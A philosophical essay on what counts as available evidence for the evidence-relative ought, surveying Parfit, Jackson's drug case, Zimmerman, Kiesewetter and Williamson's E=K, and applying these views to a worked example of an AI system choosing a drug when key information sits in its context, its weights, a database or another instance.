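# What counts as available evidence for a computationally bounded agent

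## The evidence-relative ought and the evidence it presupposes

In moral philosophy, the evidence-relative ought is what an agent ought to do given its evidence, as opposed to all the facts or its own beliefs. A doctor who prescribes the drug supported by every test and textbook does what she ought to do in this sense, even if the patient has an allergy that no test could have found. Applying this standard requires an account of what the agent's evidence is. For example, the account must specify whether the doctor's evidence includes a decisive article that she read ten years ago and has forgotten, one that lies unopened on her desk, or a conclusion that follows from figures in front of her that she has had no time to work through.

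These questions arise for any bounded agent (one with limited time, memory and computing power), including every human. They are more pressing for AI systems, which can store facts they fail to recall, look up others in a second, compute for a short or a long time, and run as many copies at once. Available evidence is evidence accessible enough to the agent to bear on what it ought to do, but how accessible it must be is disputed.

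### Three senses of "ought"

Derek Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011) distinguishes fact-relative, belief-relative and evidence-relative senses of "wrong". *Not knowing everything that matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, presents his definitions and discusses them critically. Parfit defines each sense in terms of the ordinary one, in which wrong acts are roughly those that one mustn't do. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense just when it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if the agent knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense just when it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if the agent's beliefs about those facts were true. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense just when it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if the agent believed what "the available evidence gives us decisive reasons to believe", and those beliefs were true. The same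 distinctions apply to "ought".

In a case adapted from the magazine's, an adult lets a baby eat a piece of candy that contains a deadly poison. In the fact-relative sense, the adult ought to take the candy away. If nothing about the candy hints at poison, letting the baby eat it is permissible in the belief-relative and evidence-relative senses. Now suppose the wrapper bears the words "POISONOUS TO INFANTS", and the adult reads them but fails to infer that this infant is in danger. Letting the baby eat the candy is still permissible in the belief-relative sense but no longer in the evidence-relative sense, and the two verdicts differ only because the adult didn't draw that inference.

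Kiesewetter (2011), in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*, sets the belief-relative sense aside because it would let an agent escape an obligation by failing to believe an inconvenient truth for which it has overwhelming evidence, as this case illustrates. The evidence-relative sense prevents this, but it also counts things the agent has not taken in. Parfit's definition uses the word "available" without specifying how accessible evidence must be. Kiesewetter describes a person's available evidence as the facts she would take into account if she used her rational capacities appropriately, and otherwise stays neutral about what evidence consists in. The list of questions in The Philosophers' Magazine separates what is wrong given the evidence available from what is wrong given the evidence available *to her*.

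The magazine also raises a difficulty for any ought that rests on only some of the facts. Suppose someone claims that a woman ought to do something given only that she promised to. A promise made freely binds her, but one made under duress may not, so the promise alone doesn't settle whether she ought to do it. The same holds of any other fact, so the magazine concludes that it makes no sense to talk about what one ought to do "given only" certain facts. The argument looks sound for a single fact. It is weaker against a whole body of evidence, meaning everything that counts as the agent's evidence at a time, because a body of evidence usually makes some of the missing facts likelier than others. Most promises are made freely, for example, and an agent can weigh the chance that this one wasn't. Doing so requires probabilities, which the best-developed evidence-relative theory supplies.

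### Jackson's drug case and the prospective view

The theory developed from an example that Frank Jackson published in 1991. Donald Regan had devised one with the same structure in 1980. In Jackson's example, Jill, a physician, has to decide how to treat John's skin complaint, which is minor but not trivial. She has three drugs. One will very likely relieve the complaint without curing it. Of the other two, one would cure John completely and the other would kill him, and she has no way to tell which is which.

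The natural answer is that Jill should give the safe drug, but she knows that it is not the best of the three. If she ought to do what is best given all the facts, then giving it is wrong, and she knows it. Kiesewetter argues that because rational people intend to do what they believe they ought to do, a rational Jill who accepted the fact-relative ought would have to intend *not* to give the safe drug. She would then face an even chance of killing a man she was treating for a skin complaint.

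Michael Zimmerman based a general view on the case. According to Smith (2011), in *The "Prospective View" of Obligation*, Zimmerman's book *Living with Uncertainty* (2008) compares three accounts of moral obligation. On the Objective View, an agent ought to do the best act open to her. On the Subjective View, she ought to do the act she believes to be best. On the Prospective View, which Zimmerman defends, she ought to do the prospectively best act, meaning the one with the greatest "expectable value" for her. Zimmerman relabels the drugs so that B is safe and A and C are risky, and gives a complete cure the value 50, a partial cure 40, lasting illness 0 and death −100. At even odds, A and C each come out at −25, and B at 40. He then appeals to the morally conscientious person, who never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong. Such a person would give B, so Zimmerman concludes that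 giving B cannot be wrong and that the Objective View must be false.

In its simplest form the quantity to maximize is the expected value of an act:

EV(a) = Σᵢ P(oᵢ | a, E) × V(oᵢ)

Here *a* is the act, *E* is the agent's body of evidence, the *oᵢ* are the possible outcomes, and V gives the value of each. P(oᵢ | a, E) is the probability of outcome *oᵢ* if the agent does *a*, given *E*. One multiplies each outcome's value by its probability and adds up the results. Zimmerman's own formulation is looser. According to a review of his 2014 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that one ought to choose one's "best bet", which will often be the act that maximizes expected value, and he allows for other principles where probabilities are lacking. He also allows for uncertainty about the values. The reviewer imagines that Jill could cure her patient with either of two drugs. Preparing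 one kills a dog, and preparing the other wipes out a species of lichen. Her guru tells her that one of these losses would be immense, but not which. She would do well to stick to a third, safe drug, so the value of each outcome must be an average of its possible values, weighted by how likely each is on her evidence.

The probabilities are evidential probabilities, which measure how likely a body of evidence makes a claim, regardless of what the agent believes. Before a coin toss, the ordinary evidence gives heads an evidential probability of ½, even if the agent feels sure of heads and so has a credence (actual degree of confidence) near 1.

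Maximizing expected value differs from the similar rule that one should do whatever is most likely to be best. At even odds, drug A has a 50 percent chance of being the best and drug B has no chance, so under that rule Jill should choose one of the risky drugs. Kiesewetter notes, following Jackson, that a perspective-dependent ought must not be based on this rule if it is to give the right answer in Jill's case.

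One of Smith's two objections to the argument from conscientiousness is that it draws a line in an odd place, between being certain that an act is wrong and being almost certain. Suppose Jill's philosophical evidence makes it 0.9998 likely that the Objective View is true. She would still be wise to give B, while thinking it almost certain that giving B is wrong. If a conscientious person can do that, it is hard to see why full certainty should make so much difference.

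The other objection bears directly on what counts as evidence. Harry, also a physician, can leave his patient's tremor alone or try either of two treatments. Any of these options might cure it. The worst result of doing nothing is the loss of the use of a foot. One treatment puts the left hand at risk and the other the right hand, which is far worse. Harry cannot estimate the probabilities, and a reliable senior colleague tells him only that doing nothing would fail to maximize expectable value. Smith thinks that a conscientious Harry would still do nothing, knowingly doing what the Prospective View forbids, just as Jill knowingly does what the Objective View forbids. Smith concludes that Zimmerman's form of argument would refute any account that an agent can lack the information to apply, including Zimmerman's own. Smith does not conclude that Harry's cautious rule is the true account of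 obligation.

Zimmerman revised his view in response to the case. In the version that Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes, Harry's evidence does yield sharp probabilities, but he hasn't worked them out. Zimmerman now distinguishes the evidence an agent *has* from the evidence of which she has *availed herself*, and holds that only the second determines her obligations. The reviewer tests this view on some difficult cases. In one, an agent who must act at once judges that she ought to do one thing, then finds an extra moment, reflects on evidence she had all along, and judges that she ought to do another. The revised view implies that her first judgment was true and that reflection changed her obligation, though it would be natural to say that she corrected a mistake. In another, someone borrows a book, promises to return it, and then forgets having done so. On the revised view, the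 borrower may no longer have any obligation to return it. That is hard to accept, and it shows that the problem of what counts as an agent's evidence arises even without considering computers.

Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, defends the prospective view and lists the choices it leaves open. The beliefs about the situation, the probabilities and the values can each be the ones the agent actually has or the ones it would be rational to have. Mason rejects the fully rational agent as the standard, partly because it demands too much and partly because a fully rational agent would never end up in many of the situations real agents face. Mason's standard is instead what a *reasonable* agent, someone good enough at estimating probabilities, would believe in the circumstances. Mason concedes that this is vague. It doesn't settle how much remembering, looking up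 and working out is enough, which is what one would want to know for a bounded agent.

### Why objectivists need an account of evidence too

Objectivists think that the facts settle what an agent ought to do, whether or not the agent can know them. G. E. Moore and Judith Jarvis Thomson defended this view in the twentieth century, and Graham (2021) offers what he calls a tentative defence in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*. In Graham's example, Chen can help Gomez find her wallet by switching on a light. All of Chen's evidence indicates that this is harmless, but someone has wired the switch to a bomb that will kill twenty people. Objectivists hold that flipping the switch is wrong but Chen is blameless, much as a man who mistakes someone else's jacket for his own and takes it violates the owner's rights without deserving anyone's anger. Moore made this separation of wrongness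 from blame famous. On this view, Chen would be blameworthy for *not* flipping the switch, although flipping it is wrong.

The most persuasive positive argument for objectivism, pressed by Thomson among others, comes from advice. Suppose a colleague who knows that A is the cure walks into Jill's office. The only good thing to tell her is "You ought to give A." Jill would take back her earlier conclusion and agree, rather than reply that this is false on her evidence. Her response makes sense if the facts determine what she ought to do, because her colleague then knew the answer to her question. People also seem to seek evidence in order to *find out* what they ought to do, which suggests that there was an answer before they looked.

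A follower of Parfit might answer that Jill and her colleague are using "ought" in different senses. Thomson, in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, attacked a related idea, that "ought" has a separate sense for each way in which an act can be good. In her example, a sick man asks whether he ought to take a foul-tasting medicine. If he is told that he ought to in one sense but not in another, he will just ask again. Graham and Kiesewetter, who take opposite sides in the main dispute, similarly object to splitting "ought" into subjective and objective senses, because an agent deliberating about what to do is asking one question. Kiesewetter instead answers the argument from advice by tying the ought to the evidence available at the time of action, when Jill has already heard her colleague.

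By 2008, in Kiesewetter's account, Thomson had weakened her view to roughly the claim that "ought" relates only to facts that are or could be available to some human being. Kiesewetter replies that this brings Jill's problem back. If Jill knows that someone she cannot reach knows which drug is the cure, she again has to conclude that she ought not to give the safe drug. So a body of information can be too wide for the purpose even if it doesn't include every fact.

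Graham answers the charge that objectivism leaves people without guidance by comparing a conscientious person with a purely selfish one who accepts hedonism, the theory that well-being is a matter of pleasure and pain. The selfish person can use hedonism under uncertainty by applying a reasonable decision theory to its verdicts about each possible outcome. Graham argues that a conscientious person can do the same with an objective moral theory. The reply seems good, but such a decision theory requires probabilities. If these come from the agent's evidence, the objectivist needs an account of that evidence as much as Zimmerman does. The judgment that Chen is blameless also needs such an account, since it would be hard to defend if she had been carrying a warning about the bomb in her pocket.

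We have good reason, then, to assume the evidence-relative ought when asking what evidence is. It handles Jackson's case easily. An objectivist who rejects it as an account of wrongness can still read "what the agent ought to do, given its evidence" as "what the agent would be sensible to do, and perhaps blameworthy for not doing", which raises all the same questions about available evidence.

### How an AI system holds information

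The AI systems discussed here are built around language models, programs that take in text and produce text in response. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, a collection of numbers that often runs to many billions. During training, an automatic procedure runs the model on huge quantities of text and gradually adjusts the weights to make the model better at predicting what comes next. Later stages of training adjust them further to make the model more useful. Facts in the training text leave traces in the weights, but nobody can simply read a fact off them, so the usual test is to ask the model. Encoding means that a fact is stored in the weights, and recall means that the model produces it when asked. A model can encode a fact and still fail to recall it, because one wording of a question may bring out an answer that another wording does not.

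The weights normally stay fixed while the model is in use, but the context changes. The context is the text and other input that the model is working from. It may include the operator's instructions, a user's question, several documents and whatever the model has written so far. It has a maximum length, and a new conversation usually starts with a new context.

A model produces its output in small pieces and does a limited amount of computation for each one. Many models can therefore produce intermediate text or computation, called thinking, before they answer. Each intermediate step joins the context, and later steps can build on it, much as a person does long division on paper. With more thinking, a model can solve some problems that it would get wrong if it answered quickly. Thinking also takes extra time and money, and operators often cap it.

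A model can also make a tool call, which is a request to an outside program such as a search engine, a database or a calculator. The model writes the request, and the surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the context as text. Until then, the result is not in the context, and usually not in the weights either.

Finally, an operator can run many copies of the same model at once. Each running copy, called an instance, has its own context. All instances share the facts encoded in the model's weights, but information in one instance's context reaches another only if a person or a program passes it on.

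### One choice and five pieces of information

Suppose an AI system must choose a drug for a patient. A cure is worth 100, a partial cure 80 and death −1000. Drug B partly cures everyone. The effects of drugs A and C depend on an enzyme that has two equally common forms. In patients with the first form, A cures and C kills. In patients with the second, the reverse is true. Let *p* be the probability that A would cure this patient. The expected value of A is then 100p − 1000(1 − p), or 1100p − 1000. The expected value of C is 100 − 1100p, and that of B is 80 regardless of *p*.

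| Drug | Value if A is the cure | Value if C is the cure | Expected value at p = 0.5 | At p = 0.9 | At p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | −1000 | −450 | −10 | 89 |
| B | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| C | −1000 | 100 | −450 | −890 | −989 |

The system ought to give B when A and C are equally likely to be the cure, and it still ought to when the probability *p* that A is the cure is 0.9, which makes A nine times as likely as C. It ought to give A only when 1100*p* − 1000 exceeds 80, which requires *p* to be above 54/55, or about 0.982 (odds of 54 to 1). At 0.99 (odds of 99 to 1), A's expected value is 9 points higher than B's. Someone who thinks a one percent risk of death is too high for so small a gain can assign death a lower value. At −10,000, the threshold rises to about 0.998, so the example needs stronger evidence but otherwise works the same way.

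The case can be varied in five ways. In each version, a different piece of information exists that would raise the probability that A is the cure from 0.5 to 0.99, and the other four pieces are absent.

1. A note in the context. The referral letter, which the clinic's software has already placed in the system's context, includes the result of a 99 percent accurate test: the patient has the first form of the enzyme.
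2. A fact in the weights that the system has not recalled. The context mentions that the patient has a rare inherited condition, and a paper in the training text reported that 99 in 100 people with this condition have the first form. The model would produce the figure in answer to a direct question. Nothing has prompted it so far.
3. A record one query away. The test result is in the hospital's database, and a single tool call would bring it into the context within a second or so. The system has not made the call.
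4. A long calculation from data the system holds. The context contains a family tree and the enzyme tests of dozens of relatives, and the laws of inheritance fix the patient's own probability at 0.99. Getting there would take far more thinking than the system has done. An agent with logical omniscience, certain of everything that follows from what it knows, would have the number already.
5. A record that another instance holds. A second copy of the same model is processing the patient's admission papers and has the test result in its own context. Nothing has passed it on.

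Suppose too that in every version A would cure the patient, but the system's credence that A is the cure is still 0.5 when it chooses. In all five versions, the system then ought to give B in the belief-relative sense and A in the fact-relative sense. In the evidence-relative sense, it ought to give A in the versions where the extra item belongs to its body of evidence, and B in the others. Making the query or thinking for longer would be a further act with its own expected value; the question here is which drug the system ought to give if it does neither.

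Wrongly counting the item as evidence loses more expected value than wrongly excluding it. If the system gives A when the item does not count, it falls 530 points short of the best expected value, compared with 9 points if it gives B when the item does count. This asymmetry comes from the values of the outcomes, which the formula already takes into account, so it is not a reason to draw the boundary of evidence narrowly for safety. What to put in for *E* remains open, and the rival accounts of evidence differ on nearly every item on the list.

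## The view that evidence is what the agent already holds

The strictest accounts of available evidence limit it to what is already in the agent's mind or memory. On these accounts, an unopened article on a doctor's desk is not part of her evidence, however easily she could read it. The status of an article she read ten years ago is less clear, because the accounts disagree about how much of what a person has stored in memory still counts as her evidence.

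Most of the accounts come from work in the theory of knowledge on what a person is justified in believing. In 1985 Earl Conee and Richard Feldman put forward evidentialism, the thesis that an attitude to a claim (belief, disbelief or suspended judgment) is justified exactly when it fits the evidence the person has. The thesis is not very informative without an explanation of what it is to have evidence. Perrine (2018), in *Evidentialism, Knowledge, and Evidence Possession*, tests the main proposals against a principle that evidentialists accept, that nobody knows a claim without being justified in believing it. Evidentialists therefore have to reject any proposal that implies people lack evidence for things they plainly know.

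### Current thoughts and stored information

Feldman's own proposal, from 1988, starts with everything a person has stored in her mind, including experiences as well as beliefs. An item from this stock is evidence she has only if it is acceptable, which keeps out beliefs she holds for no good reason, and available, which for Feldman means that she is currently thinking of it. Leaving acceptability aside gives the narrow view:

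*Narrow view: the evidence an agent has at a time consists of the mental states that are before its mind at that time.*

A person in a dreamless sleep still knows where she lives and whether she has a brother. She isn't thinking about anything, so on the narrow view she has no evidence for these things, and an evidentialist who accepts that view must conclude that she doesn't know them. The same reasoning applies to someone who is awake but absorbed in something else, so it would rule out nearly everything that anyone knows at any moment.

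Feldman could reply that the sleeper knows these things in a dispositional sense. Perrine answers that if knowing something dispositionally is not a way of knowing it, the reply doesn't solve the problem, and if it is, the sleeper has knowledge without justification, which evidentialists say is impossible. People also don't usually take back "she knows it" when they learn that she was asleep at the time. Feldman seems most inclined to accept the sceptical result.

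The narrow view also has trouble with agents who, unlike a sleeper, have choices to make. Suppose a nurse knows that a patient is allergic to penicillin but gives it to him because she is thinking about the next patient. On the narrow view, the allergy was not part of her evidence at that moment, so she may have done just what she ought to have done. An agent could then escape an obligation by not thinking about the facts behind it, much as the belief-relative ought lets an agent escape one by not believing them.

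Long reasoning is also a problem for the view that evidence is only what the agent is currently thinking of. Tyler Burge wrote that "any reasoning in time must rely on memory" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory*). An agent working through forty steps is no longer thinking about the first when it reaches the last. If its evidence for the early steps lapsed as soon as it stopped thinking of them, it could never have good evidence for the conclusion.

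At the other extreme is the wide view:

*Wide view: the evidence an agent has at a time is all the information it has stored.*

Kevin McCain, adapting a case of Feldman's, rejects the wide view with the example of Sara, a woman in her thirties. Sara has a deeply buried memory that it rained on the third of March when she was three. She could recall it only after years of training and therapy, which she hasn't had. If the memory were evidence she has, she would be justified in believing now that it rained that day, and she clearly isn't. The wide view looks at least as bad when Sara has to act. If someone offered her a bet on that day's weather, the view would imply that she should stake a great deal on rain, although to her this would be a blind guess.

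### What comes to mind when the question arises

McCain's own 2014 account lies between the two. It treats having evidence as a relation between an agent, a piece of information and a question, so the same memory can be available for one question but not another.

*Moderate view: an agent has p available as evidence on whether q is true just when it is currently aware of p, or is disposed to bring p to mind when reflecting on whether q is true.*

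This gives the right result for the nurse, assuming she would have thought of the allergy if she had asked herself whether to give penicillin. It also excludes Sara's memory. But Perrine argues that what an agent is disposed to think of can be a poor guide to the evidence it has. In Perrine's example, Ray is a leading scholar of child development and a racist. Early in his career he published studies that conclusively support a claim about how quickly one group of children develops certain skills. He remembers the studies and could summarize them for a jury, but when he reflects on the claim, he almost always thinks of his racist reasons and hardly ever of the studies. On the moderate view the studies are not part of his evidence, yet a court could sensibly call him as an expert witness because of them. Ray may still be unjustified in believing the claim, since he believes it for bad reasons,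 but Perrine is arguing only that he has the evidence.

One could repair the view by requiring that the agent be *able*, rather than disposed, to reflect on the question and bring p to mind in doing so. Ray has that ability and Sara lacks it, but so does Hal, whose attention span is too short for him to reflect or follow a train of thought. Hal has often visited his sister in Nashville, and whenever someone asks where she lives, he remembers the visits and answers correctly. At the moment he is thinking about something else. He surely knows where she lives, but because he can't reflect on the question, on the repaired view he has no evidence for it.

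A second repair drops the demand that the agent direct its own attention. The agent has p as evidence if it would be able to bring p to mind were something to direct its attention to the question. Ray and Hal now have their evidence, but Sara still doesn't have hers. For a bounded agent, this version counts much more information as evidence than McCain's does, because it includes information the agent would never think of unprompted but could retrieve once the question was raised.

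Perrine also rejects this version, on the grounds that a person can know something that nothing else in their mind supports. In Perrine's example, Emmett, an expert birdwatcher, gets a clear view of a male goldfinch in mountains where goldfinches are not known to live, then goes back to camp and takes a nap. While he sleeps, he still knows that he saw a goldfinch, but he seems to have no *other* stored belief that would justify this one, and his general knowledge of the area counts against it. McCain's answer to a similar case, applied here, is that Emmett is disposed to recollect the sighting as something he knows. Perrine replies that a disposition to represent the world in some way is not itself a representation of it, so it can't be evidence on McCain's own account of evidence.

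The objection is serious for evidentialism, which has to identify evidence for every justified belief. It matters less for the evidence-relative ought. When Emmett wakes up and has to decide whether to report a goldfinch, he can reason from the sighting, whatever justifies his belief that it happened.

### The problem of stored beliefs

McCain's reply is part of a wider debate about the problem of stored beliefs, which is to explain what justifies a belief while its holder is not thinking of it. Frise (2018), in *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs*, discusses an example by Alvin Goldman. Ichabod formed a belief years ago on excellent evidence. He has since forgotten all of that evidence and found no more, but he affirms the belief without hesitation whenever he thinks about the matter. At noon today he is thinking about something else. His belief seems justified, but it is hard to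 find anything in his mind at noon that justifies it. Goldman takes this as an argument against internalism, the thesis that a person's mental life alone determines what she is justified in believing.

Internalists often answer that Ichabod's disposition to recollect justifies his belief. Goldman objects that dispositions are too easy to have. A train passenger who has just woken up with his eyes still closed is disposed to have experiences, when he opens them, that would justify detailed beliefs about the landscape outside. Nobody would say that he is already justified in those beliefs. Frise replies that the relevant dispositions must not depend on new sensory information. Ichabod is disposed to believe his claim and also to believe that he believed it before, whereas the passenger would be learning about the landscape for the first time.

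That seems to be the right place for a line between memory and perception, but the idea that memory is a store is less secure than the wide view assumes. Frise surveys psychological work on how human memory reconstructs what people recall. When memory takes in information, it discards most of the detail, keeps the gist and merges this with what was there before. When a person later tries to recall it, the wording of the question and whatever she has recently thought about affect what she recalls, and how confident she feels at that moment determines whether she believes it. Frise concludes that if believing something requires a matching representation in the mind, people have no stored beliefs, only a disposition to form them again. If a belief is itself a set of dispositions, he argues, then suitable dispositions can also make it justified. Either way, what counts in memory is what the person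 would come up with in suitable circumstances, and a definition of evidence has to specify those circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Frise's related complaint that it is often unclear when someone has a disposition to recollect.

Philosophers also disagree about whether an agent's present state settles what evidence it has. In an example by Frank Arntzenius, a coin toss decides whether a traveller goes to Shangri La through the mountains or by sea. If she goes by sea, the guardians replace her memories with false memories of the mountains when she arrives. If she goes through the mountains, she keeps her true memories, but she knows that she would seem to remember the same journey if she had come by sea. If her evidence depends only on her present state, she should now be unsure which way she came. Weatherson (2020), in *Memory, belief and time*, uses a variant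 of the example to argue that evidence does not depend only on the agent's present state, and that an agent can retain a fact about the past as evidence and reason from it directly, without first inferring it from how things now seem.

### Evidence as knowledge

Timothy Williamson's account fits this idea well. He defends it in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), under the label E=K:

*E=K: an agent's total evidence is the totality of truths it knows.*

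The argument for it, as restated by Williamson, in *E = K, but what about R?*, begins with what evidence is for. Evidence rules out hypotheses that are inconsistent with it, it is what a good hypothesis explains, and it is what the probability of a hypothesis is conditional on. All of these uses require evidence to consist of propositions, things that can be true or false. They also require the propositions to be true, since false evidence would rule out some true hypotheses. Finally, the agent must have some access to these truths, and the obvious form of access is knowledge. The evidential probability of a hypothesis *h* is then simply

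P(h | e) = P(h ∧ e) / P(e)

where *e* is the conjunction of everything the agent knows.

One of Williamson's examples shows how much can depend on counting everything the agent knows as evidence. Someone draws a whole number at random from 1 to 100, and the hypothesis is that it is odd. A perfectly reliable device reports that the number is either 50 or an odd number below 50. There are 25 such odd numbers, so the hypothesis has a probability of 25/26. A second report, that the number is either 50 or an odd number above 50, would by itself give the same probability. Together the reports entail that the number is 50, so the probability falls to zero. If an agent has learned both reports but is thinking only of the first, its evidence makes the hypothesis almost certain on the narrow view but refutes it on E=K.

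E=K counts everything a person knows as evidence, including the many things she isn't thinking of. The sleeper therefore keeps her evidence, and so do Ray and Hal. Emmett's sighting needs no further support to count, since anything he knows is part of his evidence. Whether Sara's memory is evidence depends on whether a memory buried that deep is still knowledge. If McCain is right that she isn't justified in believing that it rained, and knowledge requires justification, then it isn't knowledge.

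E=K is strict about quality. Schroeder (2009), in *What Does It Take to "Have" a Reason?*, arranges accounts of having evidence from liberal to restrictive. On the most liberal accounts, a person has a claim as evidence if a belief or an experience presents it to her as true. Increasingly restrictive accounts require belief, justified belief, and knowledge, respectively. The usual motive for moving towards knowledge is that an unjustified belief shouldn't strengthen anyone's case for its consequences. Schroeder points out that one can accept this without putting a strict condition on what counts as evidence. A person with an unjustified belief has too little reason to hold it, and on his account that lack defeats any support the belief would give to anything else. A doctor's groundless belief about a drug then gives her no support for prescribing it, whether or not the belief is part of her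 evidence.

Requiring evidence to be known creates a difficulty when someone is deceived. In a case raised by Thomas Kelly, a demon gives a thinker an experience exactly like that of seeing blood on a knife. She believes that there is blood on the knife, but she does not know it, because it is false. She may not know that there *appears* to be blood either, because she may not have formed that more cautious belief. Williamson accepts that she would then have no evidence for her belief, but denies that this makes her unreasonable, because she is using the same good habits of mind that give people knowledge in ordinary conditions. This is a fair account of why nobody should criticize her. The knowledge requirement is harder to accept for the evidence-relative ought, because two people who cannot tell their situations apart may then have different obligations.

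On E=K, an agent can also be wrong about what its evidence is. A zoo visitor who sees a painted mule wrongly thinks he knows he saw a zebra, and so wrongly counts that as part of his evidence. Limited memory can also leave an agent unsure what its evidence is. Williamson describes an animal that searches its memory for a fact and gives up if no signal of success comes within, say, five minutes. Until then, it cannot know that the fact is *not* among its evidence. Williamson replies to the worry about guidance that the alternatives are no better, because people are often unsure even of what is passing through their own minds. That seems right, and it counts against the narrow view as much as against E=K. But an agent may have to act before the five minutes are up, which is a further difficulty.

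### Acting now and acting later

Kiesewetter (2018), in *What kind of perspectivism?*, starts from action. There an agent's evidence is a set of propositions that are mentally available to it, for example because it knows them. Kiesewetter takes knowledge to be enough for a fact to be included and does not insist that it is necessary. What the agent ought to do depends on its reasons, the facts that count for or against an act. For an act to be done at once, this condition applies:

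*Synchronic evidence constraint: at time t, R is a reason for an agent to do something at t only if the agent's evidence at t includes R.*

In Jackson's drug case, the fact that drug A is the cure is therefore no reason for Jill to give it. The fact that drug B would help John is a reason to give B, and the even chance that A would kill him is a strong reason against A. In *Being More Realistic About Reasons*, Littlejohn observes that this kind of filter removes some facts but doesn't settle what the rest favour, and argues that its defenders need the rule of maximizing expected value to settle it. If so, the constraint fits the formula for expected value well, because it limits what goes into *E*. But Littlejohn doubts that any such filter can make reasons and rationality always match, because some filters are too strict, and those loose enough to let in ordinary facts about the situation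 can require an agent to act irrationally.

A looser rule would count every fact the agent is in a position to know. *Epistemic cans* quotes Williamson's description of such a fact as "open to one's view, unhidden, even if one does not yet see it". In the paper's example, a man called Albert would not be in a position to know the weather outside if he were frozen in a block of carbonite. Opinions differ on whether he is in a position to know it if he is in his study and only has to get up and check. In stricter usage, he is then only in a position to *come to know*, because he has to do something first, whereas someone in a position to know need only take in and process what is already at hand.

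Both are too loose for an act that must be done at once, because coming to know takes time. Suppose Jill must give John a drug this instant, and she has a sealed envelope that names the cure, which is A. If the name already gave her a reason, she ought to give A, but she could do so only by guessing. Errol Lord, whom Littlejohn quotes, holds that reasons can require an act only if the agent is able to respond to them in a way that does the agent credit, and a lucky guess does not. Counting the name as a reason would also bring back the problem that Jackson's case makes for objectivism. Jill knows that the envelope names either A or C, so she would have to conclude that she ought not to give B. If she does have time, she ought to open the envelope now and give A a moment later.

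Many obligations concern later acts. Someone who promises on Monday to help a friend on Friday is bound from Monday on, and so ought not to leave on Tuesday for a trip that would make helping impossible. For such acts Kiesewetter offers a more general rule, which uses the idea of a decisive reason, one strong enough to settle what the agent ought to do:

*General evidence constraint: at t₁, R is a reason for an agent to do something at t₂ only if the agent's evidence at t₂ would include R if the agent acted on its decisive reasons at every time from t₁ to t₂.*

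This explains how advice can be true. Jill will treat John at t₂, and at t₁ she asks her colleague Jack what she ought to do. Jack knows that A is the cure. If she listens to him, her evidence at t₂ will include that fact, so it is already true at t₁ that she ought to give A at t₂. Jack can therefore truthfully answer the question she asked by saying that she ought to give A.

Zimmerman, whose Prospective View ties obligation to the agent's present evidence, instead takes Jill to be asking what she would be obliged to do later if both she and Jack did everything they ought to do in the meantime. Kiesewetter objects with a case called Jackass, in which Jill knows that Jack knows which drug is the cure, but Jack refuses to tell her. If both of them had done as they ought, she would now be obliged to give either A or C. So on Zimmerman's reading she can be certain that B is the wrong answer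 to her question, yet she should obviously give B. Kiesewetter's rule avoids this problem because it supposes only that Jill acts on her own reasons, and nothing she does will make Jack tell her.

A drawback of this view is that the truth of advice partly depends on whether the adviser manages to pass on the evidence. Even if A is the cure, Jack's saying "You ought to give A" may not put that fact within Jill's evidence if she has good reason to distrust him, and what he says may then be false. Kiesewetter acknowledges that untrustworthy advisers raise further questions. This result is odd, but less odd than the alternative of telling a doctor that she ought to follow a drug recommendation from someone she has every reason to think is lying.

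The same rule explains when an agent should seek more evidence. In the AI version of the drug case, suppose the system knows that the hospital's database holds the result of a 99 percent accurate enzyme test, but not what the result is. If it chooses now, its best option is drug B, worth 80. If it looks first, it can give whichever drug the result favours, with an expected value of 89. Looking is therefore worth 9 points, minus any loss from the delay. If that loss is below 9, the system has decisive reason to query the database, and because the result in fact favours A, it ought to give A once it has looked. If it still hasn't looked when the patient must be treated, it ought to give B, because gambling on A would compound the mistake of not looking.

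This division of labour makes the strict view much more plausible. Its critics complain that it rewards agents for staying ignorant, but under the general constraint staying ignorant is often itself wrong. Williamson reaches a similar result starting from knowledge. An employer closely reads the CVs of candidates of his favoured race and gender and skims the others. Everything he believes about the candidates may be knowledge, and his evidence may really favour the one he picks, but he has still gone wrong because he failed to gather evidence that an important decision called for.

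The rule helps only if the agent has some reason to look. If the system assigns only a one in ten chance that the database holds a test, the query is worth 0.9 points before deductions, and a small delay can outweigh that. If nothing suggests that a test exists, the result never enters the system's evidence. That seems right when nobody could have suspected there was a record, but it is more doubtful when the agent suspects nothing because it has been careless. Forgetting raises a similar problem. If the borrower who forgets her promise to return a book had decisive reason to write it down, she did wrong on the day she didn't. But if she took reasonable care and the note burned, the synchronic constraint implies that she has no reason to return the book on the due date.

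Time also raises a problem for facts in the agent's own memory. If an unopened envelope gives Jill no reason to act at once because reading it takes time, the same should hold of a fact that she knows but would need five minutes to recall. On E=K, however, that fact is already part of her evidence, so on the synchronic constraint it can be a reason for her now. A defender of the strict view can keep E=K and accept that result, or can apply the argument from time and treat a slow search of memory like a query, as an act to perform first. The second option seems better. On that option, an agent's evidence still includes what comes to mind as soon as the question arises, such as the allergy that the distracted nurse knew about, so the position is close to the moderate view.

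### Verdicts on the drug example

In each of the five versions of the AI drug case, the system ought to give A if its evidence includes the extra piece of information, and B otherwise.

| Where the information is | Narrow view | Wide view | Moderate view | E=K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A note in the context | B, unless the system is attending to the result | A | A, if considering the question would bring the result to mind | A, if the system knows the result |
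| An unrecalled fact in the weights | B | A | A, if considering the question would bring the fact to mind | A, if the stored fact amounts to knowledge |
| A record one query away | B | B | B | B |
| A long calculation from data in the context | B, unless the system has all the data in mind | A | A, if the data would come to mind | A, if the system knows the data |
| A record that another instance holds | B | B | B | B |

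The entries for the note are based on the assumption that a model's context is part of its mind. If the context is more like a page in front of the model, the model resembles the train passenger with his eyes shut, and an unread test result is not yet evidence even on the wide view. Treating the context as part of the mind seems more natural, since the model computes everything it writes from the context and needs no separate act to open it. But a model can give no weight to a line of text in its context, so on E=K it is still an open question whether the model knows what is in the letter.

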